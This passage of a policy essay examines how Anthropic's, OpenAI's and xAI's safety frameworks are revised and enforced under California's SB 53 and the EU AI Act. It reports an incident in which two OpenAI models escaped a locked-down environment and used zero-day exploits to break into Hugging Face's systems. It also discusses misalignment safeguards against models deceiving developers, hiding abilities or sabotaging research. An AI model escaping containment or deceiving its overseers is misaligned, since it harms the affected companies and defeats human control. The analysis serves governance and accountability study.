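| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | The same | Delay as needed until Anthropic matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
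| At least one close competitor cannot make that argument | The same | No commitment to delay |

A close race with at least one careless competitor is arguably the most likely of these situations, and it is the one where version 3.0 does not promise to delay. The change is a little smaller than it looks in the table, because Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might loosen key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul text, whose pledge not to develop or deploy a model with uncontained risks has no explicit exception for competitors' behaviour.

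Anthropic's central reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Some of the strongest safeguards may also be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

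Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its own uncertainty left it with a weak public case, and the US federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

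Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This is a serious point in Anthropic's favour, because a company that quietly weakens its definitions keeps its promise only in name, and outsiders find that change much harder to see than an open revision.

The critics accept some of this reasoning. Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to such policies. She agrees that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, but concludes that companies should not write the standards by which others judge them. She points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules under a federal regulator's oversight. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton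 Leicht's July 2024 prediction that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy at Anthropic, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But his account shows a weakness in any strict rule whose author also applies it. The worse the consequences of a positive finding for the company, the stronger its motive to read ambiguous evidence as negative. Removing those consequences makes honest reporting easier, but a finding of high risk then no longer obliges the company to stop.

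GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment from an AI governance research centre, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. For more dangerous capabilities, the policy describes the safeguards every developer should have, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

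Two kinds of publication are meant to take over much of the pledge's role. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models and explains why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards. Anthropic describes these goals in the policy as "not hard commitments" and says it will openly grade its own progress.

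For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for defeating its own biological and chemical classifiers. The method had to match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders it pays for finding ways to defeat them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the rewards programmes it had run between April and September. The goal was specific, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it, and missing it would have been embarrassing. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and missing it would not have held back any model.

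Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what someone does, a competent body can require them to justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Risk Reports clearly help with the first. External review could help with the second, but version 3.0 requires it only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public copy. At the time of the change, none of Anthropic's models required a review. A reviewer can publish a disagreement but cannot stop a release.

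### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses on competitors work differently from Anthropic's. OpenAI said that before loosening its requirements in response to a competitor's release, it would confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Google's comparison with other public models does not have to be triggered by a competitor's release.

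These clauses differ most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. OpenAI's strict requirements stay in place until it confirms that a competitor has acted carelessly, so they still apply under uncertainty. Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which situation it is in. However, Anthropic must explain its reasoning in detail if it cites competitors' actions to justify going ahead. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve the Risk Report.

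Clauses like these risk letting the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. Anthropic's clause on strong competitors can instead raise the standard, since it commits the company to match their level of care, but only if all of them are careful.

### Whether a revisable promise can bind

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, because anyone who can free himself whenever he likes is not bound. Ordinary promises avoid this problem because only the person who receives the promise can release the other from it, just as only a lender can cancel a debt. Anthropic made its pledge to the public, so nobody in particular could hold it to its word or refuse to release it.

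Hobbes's argument applies to the few people who control the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Everyone else at Anthropic has to follow the policy and cannot change it. A product manager who wanted to release Opus 4 without classifiers would have had to persuade the company's leaders to amend the rule publicly. The policy could therefore have real authority over most of the organisation but little over the people at the top.

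Even the leaders have to explain a revision to staff, recruits and critics, some of whom may leave or lose trust. A promise they can revise binds them roughly as much as these consequences deter them. That may be enough to secure an expensive set of classifiers, but it did not preserve a pledge that might have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers.

A rule's author can make revision harder by giving notice, publishing reasons, letting outsiders object, and keeping the old rule in force for decisions already under way. Changing the rule at the moment of conflict instead lets the author do what the old wording would have forbidden. Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025 looks like this second kind of revision, although the company did publish its reasons.

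Version 3.0 is harder to classify. Anthropic explained the change at length and admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. It had not yet had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise, and it said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. But it published the new version on the day it took effect, as the policy allows, which left outsiders no time to object. Anthropic was also close to facing that choice. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and relied on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

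In Version 3.0, Anthropic revised its policy publicly and gave its reasons before an expected conflict arose. That is more honest than waiting for a model to cross the threshold and then changing it. But the outcome was much the same for whether the pledge could bind Anthropic, because the company removed the pledge before it could apply in a case where keeping it would have required a great sacrifice.

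xAI, the developer of the Grok models, got round its own rule without rewriting it. In August 2025 its framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The number was precise, but xAI also decided which models it covered. Anthropic at least changed its rule openly, so readers can compare the two versions and criticise the difference.

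### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. This tightened the policy because Anthropic's managers no longer have sole control over who examines their work. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

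In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed the research threshold again. Anthropic now says that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other obstacles kept the overall rate the same, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of a runaway acceleration. The reasoning is coherent, and Anthropic admits that the idea has been hard to define. But the threshold also determines when a model counts as highly capable, and therefore when the promises to delay and the requirement for external review can apply. Three of the four revisions altered or clarified a threshold.

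Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must see the complete Risk Report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance had to see it, and Anthropic had presented them as a check on excessive redaction. Now at least 200 employees must see the full report, while the rest receive one with minimal redactions. In return, Anthropic must disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version.

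Legal duties don't fill the gap the pledge left. Shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic writes one submission for the law and a different one "for real". Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on catastrophic risks and handle differing legal definitions elsewhere. It can still rewrite the voluntary policy, the more demanding of the two, without changing the document it published to comply with the law.

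Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company suspended the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading publicly.

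Amodei presented the training delay as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger, and he described the company's measures as voluntary. They are therefore evidence about the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, not about the policy's authority. The delay also weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral delay impossible, though six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended halt the old pledge could have required. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". He hopes to formalise the new measures over time, but for now Anthropic decides when they end.

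## OpenAI's safety frameworks under California's SB 53

Anthropic could withdraw its pause pledge without breaking any law because its Responsible Scaling Policy was voluntary. In September 2025, California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which since January 2026 has legally required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. During the Act's first nine months, critics accused OpenAI three times of departing from its own safety documents, and each dispute depended on how OpenAI's wording was interpreted.

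### How the Act turns a policy into a duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the Act's name for a frontier safety framework.

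The framework must describe how the company approaches ten areas, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the dangers of using its own models internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

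The Act requires a company to "comply with" its own framework but doesn't set any threshold or safeguard itself, so the company's text determines what the law requires of it. A company that doesn't follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it.

Two other duties make it easier for outsiders to check compliance. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can include this information in a system card instead. The developer must also not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with the framework.

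This ban does not apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers only statements. For example, a company might misread its own framework, skip a required test and announce that it has complied. If the misreading was honest and reasonable, the announcement is lawful, but the company is still liable for skipping the test.

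Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether they had substantially followed their own protocols. The final law dropped the audit requirement but kept the duty for companies to follow their own frameworks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts also gave the Attorney General power to make rules about the Act's definitions, which the final law does not. An analysis by the California Assembly records that amendments added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

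A company may still rewrite its framework, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments seemed to have weakened over time without clear justification, and this requirement should help with that. But the Act does not require advance notice, so a company could relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed version, and publish its reasons several weeks later.

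### How outside documents can enter

The first of the ten matters is how the company approaches "incorporating" national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company that reviews such standards each year and adopts the ones it finds useful could probably satisfy this clause by describing that approach. The California Governor's Office (2025) summarised the clause in stronger terms than the statute uses, as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" the standards, which assumes that it has done so.

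The industry's consensus is also unclear, since a measure that one developer takes and most others do not may be best practice without being a consensus. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a company combining the best existing practices would score 75 percent for risk governance, while the median is 20 percent. For risk analysis and evaluation, the scores are 39 and 17 percent.

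An outside document can still gain legal effect if a company commits to following it. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to run a particular METR test before every release, SB 53 would require it to run that test, even though METR has no power over OpenAI. METR (2025) has also drafted framework text that marks which passages come from SB 53 and which come from elsewhere. A developer that copied this text into its own framework would be legally required to follow it.

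OpenAI avoided such a commitment in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it wrote for the Act. It describes its approach there as "informed by" ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and by the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. It also credits "industry best practices" and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. These acknowledgements show influence, but it is hard to see how a company could violate a statement that a standard informed its approach.

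SB 53's incident-reporting rules allow a much firmer kind of incorporation. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict. A company can then choose to satisfy California's reporting rules by following the designated document, but it violates the Act if it fails to meet that document's requirements. Because guidance is ordinarily non-binding, the Office could give a federal guidance document legal effect by adopting a single regulation.

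### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

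OpenAI uses three tests as warning signs of High capability, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the threshold on all of them. On one, which measures how consistently a model can exploit real flaws in web applications, it scored 90 percent, compared with 87 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI noted that high scores on all three tests do not prove High capability, but it applied the High label because it could not rule that capability out.

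The label matters because OpenAI promises in the framework not to release a High model until safeguards are in place, as Fortune (2026) reported. One required safeguard is against misalignment, where a model works against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them, hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. OpenAI must have this safeguard when its own staff use a High model on a large scale.

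The Midas Project said that OpenAI had launched the model without these misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the group's argument that the launch broke a commitment that was now legally binding. On this reading, the High label was enough to require the safeguards.

OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High cyber model needed misalignment safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. The company said it would make this more explicit in future versions.

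The added condition is sensible as policy, because a model that can hack but cannot pursue a plan for long is less likely to manage to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage its research. But that does not mean OpenAI's text included the condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher says that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

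OpenAI's own reading also required it to judge how autonomous the model was, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on its experts' judgement and on proxies such as the TerminalBench benchmark. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that it lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure this well. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, its own reading would have required the safeguards.

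OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It conceded in the system card that this monitoring did not prevent harm or meet the standard needed for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the clause applied, OpenAI had therefore probably not complied with it, and its defence depended almost entirely on the added condition.

The dispute produced no public ruling at the time. A representative of the Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

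If the condition about autonomy was new rather than a clarification of the existing framework, OpenAI had arguably made a material change, and the 30-day rule required it to publish the modified framework with a justification by 7 March. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the clause before the release, which the Act permits. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

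### Whether a model had reached "Critical"

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two models it was testing had escaped from a locked-down environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just put on the market, and the other was a stronger model that it had not released. They had reached the internet by exploiting a "zero-day", a previously unknown security flaw. Several experts asked whether this meant that a model had already reached Critical, the highest cyber level in the Preparedness Framework.

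The framework classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

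Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported the experts' case for a Critical classification. Johnston thought the models crossed the Critical threshold on a plain reading, since they had worked through a weekend, tried different routes into Hugging Face and chained several zero-days. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

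Johnston also saw a possible defence. The phrase "of all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw than those the models had used, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. This defence applies only to the first definition. The second depends on whether the attack was novel and whether Hugging Face was well defended, and people could reasonably disagree about both.

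OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the definition. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for another model, GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it gave the model that rating. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach that level under the framework.

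If Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical, OpenAI did not consider GPT-5.6 Sol to be Critical. The unreleased model used in July may already have crossed the threshold before OpenAI announced that any model had. The date matters because the promise to halt development applies once a model is Critical, and OpenAI decides when that is. OpenAI declined to answer in July and said "cannot rule out" in August, but it was already reviewing the incident, so the experts' criticism may have had little to do with the change.

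OpenAI also decides when the halt ends. The clause requires it to specify adequate standards, but no one outside the company has to approve them. Managers paused some work on Astra because of the threshold, but this did not keep the model off the market for long. OpenAI released it in early September and described it as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

The July incident also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had argued that misalignment safeguards were unnecessary because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days, which made OpenAI's position harder to defend and led Johnston to ask where the safeguards were.

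### The missing risk tiers

In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under SB 53, but in July she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. Between the two reports, on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI names this document as its framework for SB 53. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go further than the law requires. The table compares the two frameworks.

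| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks | The document OpenAI names as its SB 53 framework |
| Highest cyber level | "Critical" | "Tier 3", with almost the same definition |
| What OpenAI does at that level | Halts development until it has specified adequate standards | Deploys the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
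| Loss of control | No category of that name, but a category for AI self-improvement | Three tiers, which are "exploratory" except for self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation | No category | A category without defined tiers |

The framework that OpenAI wrote for SB 53 omits the promise to halt development that the experts relied on in July. It also covers mainly models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and internal use only where a model might get around the company's oversight.

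In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow the new framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had to give each new model a tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The group counted at least three violations.

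OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. It had published the models' results under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating.

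OpenAI's wording partly supports each side. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it room to omit them. But it also writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model, and it could not have published one for manipulation because it has not defined tiers for that category.

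The Midas Project has a better argument if it combines the framework with the statute. SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarise the results of any catastrophic risk assessment carried out under the framework. OpenAI writes in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made that estimate for Astra, it apparently had to publish a summary of the result. If it made no such estimate, it departed from its framework. OpenAI could answer that the alignment evaluations in Astra's system card amount to such a summary. A court would then have to decide whether test results count as an estimate of severity and probability.

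The missing label matters less for hacking and weapons than for loss of control. Anyone who knows that Astra is Critical can work out that it belongs in Tier 3 for hacking, because the definitions are nearly identical. But the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category for most of what the newer document calls loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had brought to public attention two months earlier.

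### Who has the final word

OpenAI interprets its safety framework first and can release a model based on that interpretation. A watchdog can object but cannot sue. The Attorney General can sue, and a court would then decide what the framework meant, possibly long after the model's release. Gallagher observes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a release.

SB 53 has no rule on how judges should treat a company's explanation of its own framework. American courts have faced a similar question about government agencies. Under a doctrine named after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), they generally accepted an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the *Auer* opinion, later objected that the doctrine encouraged agencies to write vague rules and decide afterwards what they meant. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court limited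 the doctrine to rules that are still genuinely ambiguous after a judge has used every ordinary tool of interpretation. The agency's reading must also reflect its considered judgement rather than a convenient defence.

A company has a weaker claim to such deference than an agency, because an agency is supposed to act for the public, while OpenAI is the party the framework restrains. OpenAI also announced its February reading on the same day it released the model. A judge might instead borrow the contract-law principle that ambiguous terms are read against the party that drafted them. The legislature's instruction to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes would support that choice. But courts are reluctant to penalise a defendant who could not tell what the law required, though this argument is less sympathetic coming from a company that wrote the rule itself.

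A court may also have to decide which document the law makes binding. The Act defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description, and OpenAI writes in the newer document that the two together describe its practices. The Attorney General could therefore argue that OpenAI must follow both. OpenAI would presumably answer that the Act requires one framework and that it has clearly identified which one. If a court agreed, the promise to halt development would remain voluntary. OpenAI still could not lie about it, because the Act separately bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

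This matters only if someone detects a possible violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The three disputes over OpenAI fit that prediction, since in each case outsiders compared published documents with the company's conduct and took their concerns to the press.

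The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a more favourable account, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), in November 2026. The paper describes the Act as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to stricter rules. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

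The Act does give officials some information they can use to check on developers. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report violations or serious dangers to the Attorney General. But developers write the summaries themselves, and the Act requires no inspection or audit to verify them.

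The Attorney General's office has said little in public about how it interprets frameworks. Nolan described the February dispute as a possible first test of the Act, but the office refused to discuss investigations, so companies had no official view of the clause. California's November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident may give a judge reason to examine what OpenAI had promised.

### Whether vague drafting pays

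A company can violate its framework only if the framework requires something definite. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to replace "we will" with "we may", or to add "where appropriate". This wording reduces a company's legal risk, and the company still satisfies the Act as long as it describes an approach to each of the ten matters. The deleted requirement of "specific detail" would have made such hedging harder.

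OpenAI's two frameworks give some evidence of this effect, but the pattern is selective. In the legal document, OpenAI kept its precise thresholds for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons almost word for word, probably in part because the EU's code also calls for measurable tiers. It was less definite about what it must do when a model crosses them. It replaced the commitment to halt with a decision about acceptable risk, and wrote that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. Anthropic similarly wrote a thinner compliance framework and kept its more demanding commitments in a voluntary policy.

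OpenAI may have reasons other than fear of liability. It says it wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks, and that the framework may use different definitions from the law's. A company that often revises its methods has a fair reason to keep them out of a document if it must publish a justification for each material change. Gallagher reports policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for officials to define the best standards. Ball later advised on the Carnegie report and now works for OpenAI.

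His argument is a good reason not to write tests into a statute, but it does not justify letting a company decide how definite its own commitments should be. A legislature could let each developer choose its thresholds and safeguards while still requiring it to specify what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces. The Act gives no agency a general power to make rules about that level of detail, so the state would have to act through enforcement, informal guidance or new legislation.

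The penalties are too small to counteract the incentive. If a court accepted all three of the Midas Project's September allegations and counted one violation per release, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. Gallagher gives the company's valuation as $730 billion, so that would be about $4 per $1 million of its value. A formal finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law could hurt it more than the fine by damaging its reputation, but only if a case reached a ruling.

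Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act centers on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher criticizes both laws for leaving the substance and the verification to the companies. New York will also require developers to register with the state from November 2026, before the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News and Mondaq. Registration helps officials identify which companies to watch, but it doesn't make vague commitments easier to enforce. Illinois has gone further by adding audits.

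## The EU Code of Practice compared with harmonised standards

California lets a developer write its own safety framework and then holds the developer to it. The European Union's AI Act instead sets out, mostly in broad terms, what every company offering a general-purpose model in Europe must do, and leaves much of the detail to voluntary documents. One of these, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, has existed since July 2025. Harmonised standards would give companies more legal protection, but the EU doesn't yet have any for general-purpose models.

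### The duties and two ways to meet them

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), these duties normally apply even if a company only builds the model into its own product. The Act exempts some purely internal uses, but only for models without systemic risk.

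Systemic risk is the danger that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that EU rules cover more models, risks and harms than any current US state law.

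Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice covering both sets of duties. Negotiators added the codes in closed talks on the final text, though neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had proposed them in their official positions. The resulting Code has three chapters. The Commission describes the first two, on transparency and copyright, as a way for any provider to demonstrate compliance with Article 53. The third, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies subject to Article 55.

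Harmonised standards come under Article 40. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that meet one.

### Demonstrating compliance and being presumed compliant

Suppose the European Commission doubts that a developer has properly assessed the risk of its model helping hackers. If the developer followed a harmonised standard on the subject, the burden of proof is on the authorities, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on standards. A developer that followed the Code can offer its tests and reports as evidence, but the Commission can find them insufficient without first having to overturn a presumption that the developer complied.

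The EU confirmed this difference in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In a recital, an explanatory passage before a law's binding articles, the legislature wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. The original *Article 56* allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying EU law, and give it "general validity" across the Union, which could have made the code considerably stronger. The amended *Article 56* removes that power. The Commission instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, after taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives.

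Since the amendment, the Commission has had no procedure for approving a code, but Article 53 still refers to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" one. The recital mostly resolves this by stating that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission endorsed the current Code in August 2025.

A company that follows neither the Code nor harmonised standards must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56* summarises the rule. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a company could compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about their methods. The IAPP, an association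 of privacy professionals, reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that signatories could expect a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty.

The Code is therefore voluntary but hard to ignore. A company can depart from any measure in it, but the Commission is then likely to judge the company's alternative against that measure. The Code is more than influential, because a company has to explain a departure, but there is no legal duty to follow it, because the Commission can accept the explanation.

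### How the Code can affect a fine

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

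The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to comply with certain requests, or denies access to a model. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not a separate ground for a fine. A signatory that skips one of the Code's tests has infringed Article 55 only if its remaining work falls short of what the article requires.

When the Commission sets a fine, however, Article 101 requires it to take account of commitments made in codes of practice. This gives the Code a definite legal effect, though the article doesn't specify how much weight the commitments carry or whether they raise or lower the fine. The natural reading is that sincere efforts to keep them should reduce it. Signing could also hurt a company that then ignored the Code. It could hardly claim not to know what careful developers were expected to do, so the Commission could prove negligence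 more easily.

A voluntary promise can also become binding during an investigation. If the Commission finds signs of a serious systemic risk, the provider may offer measures to reduce it, and the Commission can make that offer binding by decision under Article 93. If the provider took a measure's wording from the Code, the decision would make that measure a legal obligation, whatever later happened to the Code. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office a similar power over certain AI systems, rather than models, and breaking those commitments is punishable by a fine.

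### From "assess and mitigate" to particular measures

Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". That sentence does not specify which risks to examine, how to measure them or when to stop. The Code's safety and security chapter divides the task into steps, which are easiest to follow for a developer preparing a model that might help with cyberattacks.

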